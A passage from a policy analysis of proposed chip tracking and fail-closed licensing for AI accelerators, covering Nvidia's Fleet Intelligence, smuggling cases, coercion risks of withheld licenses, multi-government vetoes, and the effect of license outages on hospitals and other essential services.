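The two positions can be reconciled, since a company may be able to build a location check without knowing how well it will work on millions of chips in many countries. Trade associations have asked for validation "at a global deployment scale" before any requirement takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can validate a mechanism at that scale without deploying it. The June text partly addresses the SIA's complaint about on-chip mechanisms by letting Commerce accept audits instead.

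None of this shows that licensing is feasible. A tracking system that wrongly flags one chip in a thousand creates work for inspectors, but a licensing system with the same error rate stops lawful owners' chips from working. Even if Nvidia did tell Foster that tracking was easy, that is weak evidence that it could make a fail-closed lock reliable enough for a hospital.

### Nvidia's requirement for overseas cloud companies

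Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centers, in December 2025, and confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether the tool could prevent smuggling, Nvidia didn't answer directly. It said governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion", which it called "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had.

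By November 30, Nvidia was presenting the same software, Fleet Intelligence, as a tool against smuggling. The company announced that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States would be required to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Three days later, chief executive Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, where, Faisal reports, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

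Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It combines server data with measurements of communication delay (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the tracking requirement.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, which is only about as many as one frontier developer uses for a large training run. The new requirement will raise that number, but it doesn't apply to universities or to companies that buy chips for their own use.

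Fleet Intelligence is read-only, so a failed audit would not stop the chips already installed. Nvidia could in theory choose to punish the customer by refusing further sales or support.

### How much smuggling there is

Supporters of stronger controls can cite some large cases. In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. A headline on Wccftech's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China* puts the value at $2.5 billion. At an illustrative $30,000 each, that would be about 83,000 accelerators, or fewer if the figure includes the rest of each server.

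In another March case, prosecutors said two Americans and a Chinese national had plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is about $283,000 each, so the "chips" may have been servers holding several accelerators.

The research group C4ADS (2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026, through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. It also traced the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny. The $4.6 billion figure describes the importer and is not an estimate of smuggling.

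CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. This is the largest number cited in the debate, but it has little to do with licensing. TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs, and a front company for Huawei would be very unlikely to order chips that needed an American license to run.

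Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled accelerators. CNAS (2025) argues for location checks partly because they would produce data on the scale of smuggling. Nvidia may be right that smuggled chips are a "drop in the bucket" as a share of China's computing power, but even 83,000 accelerators would be enough for a very large AI project.

### What licensing would add to inspections

Inspectors can be fooled. The Washington Examiner describes a case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act provides for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare.

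The government also has few people to send. In April 2026, experts and lawmakers raised concerns about staffing shortages in US export control (S&P Global, 2026). Senator Cotton's office cites smugglers' concealment methods as a reason for location checks, but concedes that no tool is foolproof.

Location checks help detect dummy servers, because an empty case can't sign a reply with a real chip's key. But Avellar and Grunewald note that a delay-based check offers limited visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when a smuggler can divert them. If a diverted chip never replied, the authority would know something was wrong, but the chip would still work for whoever had it.

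The best argument for licensing over tracking is that a licensed chip eventually stops working if it doesn't check in, so the authority doesn't need to find it or persuade a foreign government to seize it. But licensing would add work to an export-control system that is already short of staff. Delays would also do more harm than under tracking, where a late inspection is a nuisance, because a late license approval can shut down a data center.

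### Easier exports in return for a lock

Some supporters propose looser export controls in return for security features on chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that a blanket ban has to cover every country suspected of helping smugglers, as well as the target country. A January 2025 rule extended some form of restriction to all but 18 countries, though the Commerce Department said that May that it would not enforce the rule. The proposal says such bans make American companies less competitive and could push countries toward other suppliers. If chips had security features that made diversion harder, the government could allow more exports.

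The June text of the Chip Security Act would require Commerce's first report to include any recommendations for more flexible export rules on chips with security mechanisms. Later reports would have to include any such recommendations for chips with stronger mechanisms. The bill does not itself relax any rule.

The offer would be worth most to buyers who can't get advanced accelerators. For a university in a restricted country, a chip that might stop during a licensing outage is better than no chip. A buyer in a country that already has unrestricted access would get a less dependable product and nothing in exchange. If licensing applied only to exports that the government would otherwise refuse, far fewer lawful users would bear the risk, but the authority could no longer order a general halt.

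### Costs, competitors and older chips

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would give attackers new ways into the systems that advanced chips run, including those of US allies. A flaw in a location check might reveal where a chip is or let someone interfere with it. Licensing would increase the risk, because a flaw in a license check might also let an attacker stop the chip.

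Nobody seems to have a firm figure for what these measures would cost, and the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to produce one. For licensing, that figure would have to include the engineering, the signing service, and the computing lost when the service fails.

Buyers could also turn to foreign chips without a lock. The June text addresses this by letting Commerce waive the bill's requirements if it finds that they place an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that its existing export powers haven't dealt with the supply of rival foreign chips. Commerce would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Waiving the tracking requirement would be fairly simple to carry out, but waiving licensing would be harder because chips already in use would still need new licenses.

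The Chip Security Act would apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it wouldn't cover accelerators already in foreign data centers that stay there. A chipmaker could offer a firmware update that adds a license check to those chips, but their owners would have little reason to install it, and smugglers would have none. Licensing would therefore first burden new, lawfully sold accelerators, while chips already smuggled would keep working without it.

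### The July 2026 bill on AI models

The bipartisan kill-switch bill of July 2026 applies to AI models, not chips. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to throttle or shut down a model, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026). The bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, sets fines of up to $20 million a day, and exempts incidents during red-teaming, when testers try to make a model misbehave.

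Unlike a licensed chip, a model would keep running unless the department ordered it shut down, so a computer failure or an absent official in Washington would not interrupt anyone's work.

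## Withholding authorization as a means of pressure

A licensing authority can shut down a company's data center by leaving its renewal requests unanswered. The chips stop working when their licenses expire, so the authority doesn't need an inspector, a court order or the owner's cooperation.

The power to withhold authorization gives the authority influence over owners even if it never refuses anyone. Suppose a cloud company abroad rents out 50,000 licensed accelerators. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, a complete stop would cost it $2.4 million a day. The company is considering a new customer whom the authority's government dislikes. Even without a threat, if its managers see a 5% chance that accepting the customer would lead to a ten-day stop, the expected loss is $1.2 million, which may be more than the customer is worth.

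*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that operating licenses would give a government "substantially more power over individual users", which the government could abuse. Petrie and colleagues had argued in 2024 that a determined government could get similar control without special hardware by letting only licensed cloud companies buy powerful chips and making those companies monitor and control their customers. That is true, but the companies' staff would have to carry out each instruction, and they could object or go to court while the machines kept running. If a hardware license has lapsed, the chips are already off when the lawsuit begins.

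### Four kinds of refusal

A chip stops in the same way whatever the reason for the refusal, but the owner's remedy depends on that reason.

| Kind of refusal | Example | What might restore the license |
|---|---|---|
| Under a published rule | The owner failed a required inspection | Correcting the fault, or proving the inspector wrong |
| Political coercion | A government wants concessions from the owner's country | A deal between governments |
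| Commercial pressure | A chipmaker that signs licenses wants a customer to stop buying from a rival | Giving in, or a competition lawsuit |
| Abuse by an insider | An employee of the authority takes a bribe to block a company | A colleague who notices and reverses the change |

It can be hard to tell whether a government is withholding authorization to enforce a rule or to apply pressure, because a government that wants to apply pressure will usually cite a rule. A criterion as broad as "national security" could cover both a smuggler and a lawful company with unpopular customers.

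Commercial pressure could come from established AI companies as well as the chipmaker. Ansari warns that these companies could capture the regulator, getting it to serve their interests, and that central control over computing could suppress academic and open-source research. A large developer could gain a lot if a smaller competitor's license renewals were always a few days late.

An insider needs less access to refuse licenses than to forge them. Forging takes the signing key or control of the computers that use it, and requiring a quorum of key holders makes both harder to get. To block a company, an employee might only have to add it to a list of banned owners. The approval software would then reject the company's requests before they reached the key holders, even if every key holder would have signed.

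A reserve helps against this kind of abuse because the authority does not want to refuse the company. An owner with seven days of allowance left can use them to find someone who will correct the list. In political coercion, however, the officials who hear the complaint may be the ones who ordered the refusal.

### Services that suppliers have already cut off

Suppliers and governments have cut off other kinds of technology remotely, though the public accounts often conflict.

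In February 2025, the US government imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said that the company had never stopped serving the court. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected, but it is unclear from public accounts whether the company or the court made the decision.

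The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, in July 2025. Within days, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying that it had paid for the products in full and that neither US nor Indian law required Microsoft to act. It said Microsoft had based the cutoff on its own reading of the European sanctions. Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off.

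In both cases, government sanctions led to the loss of a private company's services. Having a chipmaker sign the licenses would therefore not keep politics out of the scheme, because the chipmaker must obey the laws of the countries where it does business. It may also be more cautious than those laws require.

The third case looks more commercial. In November 2024, solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working for buyers in the United States and elsewhere. Inverters convert the current from solar panels into the kind that homes and the grid use. Reuters later reported that the shutdown came from China but could not determine how many inverters it affected. The shutdown led to a dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, an American supplier, which said it had no control over inverters that didn't carry its brand. Accounts differ on whether someone sent a command or an automatic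 check locked devices sold outside their authorized region.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned 19 days later, on July 1. If the department had withheld chip licenses for those 19 days instead, every chip with a weekly license and a seven-day reserve would have been off for at least the last five days. The same reserve would have kept most chips running through an interruption as long as Nayara's.

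### What makes a threat credible

How much a refusal would hurt an owner depends on how soon the owner could replace the chips:

days without computing = days needed to replace the chips − days of allowance left

Suppose a company has 10,000 accelerators with ten days of allowance left, and would need 180 days to buy and install chips from another supplier. If authorization were withheld, the company would lose 170 days of computing, or 40.8 million chip-hours, worth $81.6 million at $2 each. It might accept any demand that cost less than that. If it could rent suitable chips elsewhere within 20 days, the loss would fall to $4.8 million, and the threat would be much weaker. With 180 days of allowance and no restarts, it would lose no computing time.

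Cutting off one customer for political reasons also hurts the authority, because other customers will see that it could happen to them and some will buy their next chips elsewhere. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues, which found that very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up a rival country's own chip development. Frequent refusals of authorization would probably have the same effect.

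Buyers can switch suppliers only if someone else makes comparable chips. As of 2023, Taiwan's TSMC dominated the manufacture of the most advanced processors, and Ansari names Samsung and Intel as the only other producers. This concentration would let a few governments require locks, and it also makes a threat to withhold licenses more credible. Both advantages would shrink as other countries learned to make good accelerators.

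A chipmaker that refuses a license risks losing sales. If a government signs the licenses instead, the chipmaker still bears most of that loss, so the government might make threats that the chipmaker would never make for itself.

Withholding a license is easy to reverse. An authority can resume signing as soon as it gets what it wants, with no seized machines to return or damage to repair. This makes refusal a convenient bargaining tool and may tempt officials to use it in disputes that would not justify a seizure.

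### China and the H20

A dispute over Nvidia's H20 gives some idea of how a government might react if it thought a foreign power could switch off its chips. The H20 is a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. In July 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales, which it had blocked in April. About two weeks later, on July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, as CTV News reported.

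The Chinese regulator gave two grounds for its accusation, according to TRT World (2025). US lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Congress had not passed the tracking proposal, and CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* notes that there was no public evidence for the accusation and that the regulator had not identified the experts.

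Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no "backdoors" that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The regulator had demanded an explanation and supporting documents under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), such a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law.

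The effect on sales is hard to isolate. Fortune (2025) reported in late August that Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in its latest quarter, but that quarter ended on July 27, four days before the summons. Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if the "geopolitical" issues were settled. According to TrendForce, H20 sales for that quarter were about $50 million, or 1% to 2.5% of the estimate.

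Suspicion of the chips is only one possible reason for the lack of large orders from China. The US government planned to take 15% of the proceeds from these sales but had not yet published a rule. PC Gamer reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said Chinese customers wanted to be sure their own government would welcome the purchases. Kress later attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitical tensions and growing competition.

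Sales of the more powerful H200 also depended on both governments. In January 2026, the US government began reviewing H200 export applications case by case, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Nvidia still reported no H200 revenue from China after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, traveled to Beijing with President Trump's delegation, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth*.

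In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of data-center products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On November 17, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* (2026) reports that the halt came despite US approval, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason.

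Beijing had by then restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong. At an illustrative $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion. China would have reasons to protect its own chip industry even if it trusted Nvidia completely, so fear of a kill switch can't fully explain the restrictions. But Beijing already dislikes needing American permission to buy chips, so it would hardly welcome a licensing system that also required permission every week to run them.

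A buyer also can't assume that the fear of lost sales will restrain a seller with many other customers. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang had called China a $50 billion opportunity and that Chinese competitors were catching up. Yet in the quarter when Nvidia sold China those $2.4 billion of Hopper products, it reported total revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier. China accounted for only about 2% of it.

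Chinese companies were also short of computing power. AsiaOne reports that their demand was growing, while several of the largest internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Reducing dependence on a foreign supplier can worsen such a shortage if domestic substitutes aren't ready.

### Nvidia's argument against kill switches

In an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, stated the company's position that its chips do not have kill switches and never should. CPO Magazine interpreted the post as addressed to American lawmakers at least as much as to China.

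Reber's main objection is that kill switches and built-in backdoors create "single points of failure". Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of security so that one flaw can't shut it down. If every chip had a kill switch, anyone who gained control of the switching system could stop them all. Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the customer shouldn't be driving. Reber says remote wiping on a phone is different because it is an optional feature that the owner controls.

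The post's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the NSA developed and the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave American agencies a way to read them. According to CPO Magazine, few manufacturers adopted it, and a 1994 research paper showed that a 16-bit check protecting the government's access was weak. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could find a working one by trial and error and keep the encryption while shutting the agencies out. The government ended the project in 1996.

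The Clipper Chip is reasonable evidence that buyers avoid products with built-in government access. It is weaker evidence that criminals would take over a kill switch, because the flaw found in 1994 helped users escape the government's control. The closer parallel in chip licensing is a smuggler bypassing the license check.

Much of Reber's case concerns secrecy. In the post, Reber attacks controls that work "without user knowledge and consent" and says there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor. Licensing proposals, however, are public, and the owner of a licensed chip would know that it needed renewals. Petrie and colleagues want the FlexHEG design to be open source so that anyone can inspect it, and they want the hardware never to report to an outside party without the owner's permission and review.

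A buyer who could have chosen an equally good chip without a lock has meaningfully consented to the lock, but a buyer with no alternative has only tolerated it. Reber's parking-brake comparison also still applies when the lock is disclosed, because a dealer who tells every customer about the remote control can still stop their cars.

Licensing would also give one office power over every licensed chip. Backup servers and spare keys protect against technical failures, but they don't help if one official can order all of them to stop signing licenses. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this objection, since buyers' distrust of a lock could reduce its sales. It also sells virtual GPU software that cuts off computing when a license lapses, though customers can usually run the GPU without that software. Neither fact removes the risk of giving one office this power.

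### Limiting the authority's discretion

Some proposed restraints limit an authority's reasons for refusing a license. *International Security Applications* says that an agreement should address only genuine threats to international security, and that governments could write protections against abuse into national laws or constitutions. It also proposes putting enforcement features only on specialized AI chips, not on personal devices. Owners can use published criteria to predict a refusal, and a court can judge the refusal against them, but "genuine threats" would need a much more specific definition for either use.

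Region locking can also prevent the authority from singling out one owner. Under this rule, a chip works only if it can show that it is close enough to an approved server. *International Security Applications* considers region locking less open to abuse than individual licenses, because the server operator can choose where chips work but not which chips work there. It would protect an unpopular company in a city with many other data centers, but not a whole country that the operator wanted to cut off.

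Notice and appeal are ordinary protections for people who need a government's permission to operate. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must usually give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply before it withdraws a license. If the holder applies on time to renew a license for a continuing activity, the existing license remains in force until the agency decides. A fail-closed chip's license, by contrast, expires even if the authority is still considering the renewal request.

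Those protections might not apply to chip licensing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control functions from them and from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review. If Congress built a licensing scheme on its export-control powers, it would have to add a right to notice and appeal separately.

Even a good appeal process would be too slow for weekly licenses. If the authority had to give 30 days' notice of a refusal and an appeal took another 60, a chip that can run for at most 14 days without renewal would stop more than two weeks before the notice period ended. For the appeal to be useful, the authority would have to keep renewing the license for all 90 days. A smuggler could also appeal and get the same 90 days of computing. The Administrative Procedure Act allows exceptions to its notice rule for willful violations and for public health or safety.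 A licensing law could do the same, but a government applying political pressure might then claim an exception.

A guaranteed minimum license length would be a simpler safeguard. If every license had to last at least 90 days, the authority couldn't threaten an owner with a shutdown next week, and chips would keep running while governments negotiated. But an emergency halt could then take 90 days or longer. The guarantee would also protect owners little if the authority could shorten licenses later. In the FlexHEG design, each firmware update sets its own lifetime, so the governments that approve updates could reduce it from three months to one.

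Petrie and colleagues also suggest a milder way to get owners to install new rules. Chips with current firmware could be designed not to work with chips whose firmware is out of date, or to send them advanced models. Chips with outdated firmware would still work on their own. The researchers are unsure whether this would be a strong enough incentive.

The strongest protection against this pressure would be to leave out enforcement. Petrie and colleagues say that chips used only to verify claims about their work would give governments no new coercive power. Such chips could help countries check compliance with a treaty, but a thief could keep using a stolen one.

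### Several governments, several vetoes

Dividing licensing authority among governments can make coercion harder, depending on which decisions need their agreement. *International Security Applications* suggests accepting a license from any one of several major states to protect against abuse. This would help a company that had offended only one government, but any one of those governments could also keep a smuggler's chips running against the wishes of all the others.

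The basic FlexHEG arrangement in the same paper gives each approving government a veto, because all of them must sign any new rules. This makes it hard for one country to impose rules that serve only its own interests. But each set of rules expires after, for example, three months, and if the governments can't agree on an update by then, every chip locks down. One government could use that deadline to demand concessions, especially if it had secretly found a way around the lock and could keep its own chips running when everyone else's stopped.

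The proposed solution is to let a smaller group extend the existing rules when there is no agreement on new ones. Each version of this has a weakness:

- If one government can extend the rules, it could do so secretly after agreeing to stricter ones, and run some of its data centers under the old rules.
- If a majority is needed and there are three approving governments, any two can block an extension and make demands of the third.

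Remote attestation could show which rules a chip is using, but a government could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and so couldn't report. A second proposed remedy is to keep each government's signing key in a device that won't sign two conflicting sets of rules. *International Security Applications* leaves the details to further research.

Majority voting on the rules themselves would prevent a single government from blocking everything, but it would let the others act against that government. For example, they could approve a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly in that country. According to the paper, major states are therefore likely to demand a veto. Smaller states might have to share one as a group.

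Some governments might want the vetoes as a means of pressure. If each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing, countries that had fallen behind could press the leading countries to slow down or share their technology. *International Security Applications* doesn't expect them to use this power regularly, since the possibility would be enough to get the leading countries to negotiate. For a company whose chips are used as leverage, this is still coercion, even if it makes the balance between governments more stable.

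FlexHEG chips could fall back on permanent basic rules, which would reduce what a veto could take away, especially if the rules also allowed the use of AI models already confirmed to be safe. The paper compares these rules to a bill of rights. They would protect everyday uses better than the development of new models, but would be very difficult to build into early versions.

Ansari concludes that shared control over disabling chips is a concept that nobody has designed in detail. The related idea of joint approval for training runs leaves open questions such as who chooses the signatories and how much delay their approval would add. Ansari also thinks that better engineering alone can't settle the dispute over sovereignty. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off their reactors remotely.

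Countries would also differ in how easily they could leave. Petrie and colleagues note that a country that can make its own chips could withdraw gradually by making accelerators without the lock. A country that imports all its accelerators would have to find a supplier willing to sell it unlocked ones before its existing licenses ran out.

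## Hospitals, power grids, military and disconnected sites

For most owners, a stopped accelerator means lost money. At a few sites, it could also injure people, and the owners of those sites would have the best case for special treatment.

### Chips inside equipment and chips in data centers

Nvidia says its GPUs are built into CT scanners, MRI machines, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar tracking systems and city traffic-management systems. It published the list to argue against kill switches, so it had a reason to choose alarming examples, though the list also includes casino machines. In all of these, the GPU is one part of a larger system. A CT scanner, for example, measures X-rays from many angles and needs a computer to turn the measurements into a picture. If the GPU doing that work stopped, doctors couldn't use the scanner, even if everything else in it worked.

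A hospital can also depend on accelerators it doesn't own, for example by sending its scans to software that runs in a cloud company's data center. The cloud company would then apply for the licenses, and the hospital might have no contact with the licensing authority. The same accelerator could analyze brain scans and train a shopping assistant at different times of day.

Most licensing proposals concern data-center chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023. They conclude that rules for these chips could leave most other activities alone. That is probably true of scanners and cars, but the estimate doesn't measure how many essential services rent the covered chips.

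The June text of the Chip Security Act would require tracking, not licensing. Huizenga's text excludes ordinary central processors, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centers. A licensing law might set the same limits, and the table shows what it would cover if it applied in every country.

| Use | Where the chip is | Would the law cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| CT or MRI scanner | Inside the machine | Usually not |
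| Radar tracking of aircraft | Inside the control system | Only if the system uses data-center chips |
| Scan analysis that a hospital rents | In a cloud company's data center | Yes |
| Electricity forecasts on rented accelerators | In a cloud company's data center | Yes |
| Military computing with no internet connection | On the site | Yes, unless the law exempts it |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes giving each chip a budget of arithmetic operations, to limit the effect to large training runs. But a per-chip budget can't distinguish a chip in a training run from one in a hospital. Suppose a developer spreads a run of 10²⁶ operations (the reporting threshold in a since-revoked 2023 US executive order) over 100,000 chips, so that each chip does 10²¹ operations. A hospital's accelerator that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and is busy a tenth of the time, reaches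 the same total in about 116 days. A budget small enough to interrupt the training run would therefore also stop the hospital's chip within four months, unless the authority renewed the budget.

Licensing could also reach services that already exist. Petrie suggests that if the law can't force owners to install the licensing firmware on chips they have already bought, the government could make installation a condition of easier approval for future purchases. Warranty coverage could also depend on it. A hospital's software might then depend on the licensing authority after running for years without it.

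### On or off as the safe state

Engineers use "safe state" for the condition a system should end up in when something fails, which depends on the accident they are trying to prevent. A regulator worried about a dangerous training run would want an accelerator to turn off, but a monitor in intensive care should stay on because a patient's heart could stop while the screen is dark.

If a tree falls on a power line, the safe state for that line is off, but the rest of the grid should stay on. A protective relay disconnects the line within a fraction of a second. These relays have their own processors and don't depend on rented accelerators, which are more likely to be used to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. An operator that lost its forecasts could go back to an older method and keep more power stations ready, so a shutdown of the accelerators would probably raise costs before it interrupted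 anyone's electricity. That could change as operators hand more decisions to AI. O'Gara and colleagues warn that successful attacks could cause significant harm if AI runs essential services.

After a blackout that outlasted a data center's generators, chips with security blocks would also need new licenses before they could help with the recovery.

Whether a military system should keep running when its license fails depends on its use. A system that warns of incoming missiles should stay on, while most people would want an autonomous weapon to stop. Licensing cannot easily make this distinction because the lock applies to the whole chip. If an accelerator serves an intensive care ward and a model developer on the same day, an expired license affects both in the same way.

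### Nuclear weapons and the always/never rule

The closest precedent for this conflict is the control of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in a US Department of Defense handbook, describes an informal "always/never rule" that a weapon must always work when it is supposed to and never detonate when it isn't. One device for the "never" half is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code.

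The American military resisted PALs at first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness, and they thought readiness mattered more. The military came to accept PALs partly because the government could spread locked weapons among more bases in a crisis without losing control of them. Supporters of chip locks propose a similar trade, in which chipmakers that adopt the locks could export more easily.

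Both halves of the rule are now expressed as probabilities. The handbook requires that the chance of a premature detonation in normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. For the other half, Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. The instruction defines the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out.

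Chip licensing needs a similar figure for the probability that a lawful user's chip will have a valid license when it needs one. Petrie's goals for security blocks give a figure for theft, 10,000 chips or more, but not for how often a lawful user's chip may stop by accident.

A lock may offer little protection if the people who operate it care more about readiness than security. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that crews of American Minuteman missiles had to set an electronic lock to a code before firing, and that until 1977 the code was eight zeros, which every crew knew. But the Pentagon told Congress that such a code had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

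The documents Blair quotes are hard to reconcile with the denial. The 1973 technical manual says the switches stay at eight zeros under normal conditions, and Blair says the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. In 1977 the Air Force installed panels that required a code from outside. Blair says it wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty, and needed a working lock because only one person would be awake.

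An authority could weaken a chip lock without anyone admitting it. Officials who feared being blamed for a hospital death might sign ten-year licenses for every hospital that asked. The chips would still check their licenses, but the check would stop almost nobody.

The comparison with nuclear weapons understates the problem for chips. A nuclear weapon sits unused almost every day, so a permissive action link (PAL) that wrongly stays locked does no harm until there is an authorized order to use the weapon. A hospital uses its accelerator every day, so a license failure does harm the day it happens. The government also owns the weapon and controls the code, whereas a chip's owner depends on someone else to sign the license.

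### A hospital without licenses for a week

Suppose a hospital rents 15 accelerators to run software that marks possible strokes and tumors on scans. Its contract promises 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. Then a fault blocks the renewal of the chips' licenses for seven days, just as the old ones run out:

7 days = 10,080 minutes, and 10,080 ÷ 52.6 ≈ 192 years of permitted downtime

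Even if nothing else ever failed, a seven-day outage could happen only once in about 190 years without exceeding the target of roughly 53 minutes of downtime a year on average. One such outage every 20 years would average 504 minutes a year, almost ten times the limit. Nobody could show by testing that a new licensing system was reliable enough to meet the target.

The hospital's preparations change the result:

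| Preparation | Time without the software | Years of permitted downtime used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 192 |
| Three-day reserve | 4 days | 110 |
| Seven-day reserve, chips stay powered on | None | 0 |
| Second supplier unaffected by the fault, one hour to switch | 1 hour | 1.1 |
| Second supplier affected by the same fault | 7 days | 192 |

Depending on what has failed, the second supplier solves the problem almost completely or not at all. If someone has mistakenly put the first cloud company on a list of banned owners, the second company's chips will still work. If the authority's signing service has failed and neither company has a reserve, both stop. The hospital should therefore ask a backup supplier how much reserve its chips keep and whose signature they need, as well as where its data centers are.

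A manual fallback doesn't improve the availability figure, but it may help patients more than any other measure. Suppose the hospital takes 300 scans a day and its radiologists work a combined 32 hours a day. They can read 320 scans a day with the software, at six minutes each, and 240 without it, at eight minutes each.

The hospital then falls 60 scans behind each day, or 420 by the end of the week. When the software returns, the radiologists can clear only 20 old scans a day on top of the new ones, so the backlog lasts another three weeks. If they read the urgent scans first, most of the harm is delay for patients who can wait. This fallback requires enough staff who can read scans without the software, so a hospital that had cut its staff because the software was so good would not have it.

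### What the remedies would cost enforcement

Exempting devices is the simplest remedy, and US export rules already contain something like it. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 774*, equipment specially designed for medical treatment mostly falls into the least restricted class of goods, even if it contains parts that would face stricter controls on their own. The parts must be essential to the equipment, normally sold with it and exported with it. The rule was still in place in July 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 774*.

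The rule doesn't mention AI chips, but a similar exemption from licensing would suit a CT scanner. The license issuer couldn't stop the chips in exempt machines, but each machine holds few of them. The exemption wouldn't help the hospital in the example, because its rented accelerators are ordinary data-center chips. The existing rule also leaves out medical research, so a laboratory that used the same scanner software to develop a treatment might not qualify.

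An exemption for users could cover rented chips. The Chip Security Act would let Commerce vary its requirements by region and by party, and a licensing law could similarly set different rules for hospitals. But a hospital's cloud company has many other customers, so exempting the whole company would free far too many chips from licensing. The company would probably have to reserve some chips for exempt customers only, and the authority would have to rely on the company's reports or on inspections to know who was using them. If the authority had trusted the wrong company, it couldn't correct the mistake by refusing the next license, because the exempt chips wouldn't need one.

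Long licenses keep that possibility but delay it. With 90-day licenses and a 90-day reserve, the hospital's chips could run through any outage of up to 90 days if the power stayed on. But a chip that the authority wanted to cut off could also run for up to 180 days, and an emergency halt would take just as long to reach it. That delay may be acceptable for a few thousand hospital chips, but it would defeat the purpose of licensing for a whole cloud company.

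An emergency override would let a hospital keep its chips running first and explain afterwards. HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, takes a similar approach to patient records. Its security rule requires organizations that hold electronic records to have a procedure for obtaining necessary information in an emergency, and to record and examine activity in their systems. Many hospitals call this kind of emergency access "breaking the glass". A doctor opens a record they can't normally access, gives a reason, and may have to defend that reason to the privacy office later.

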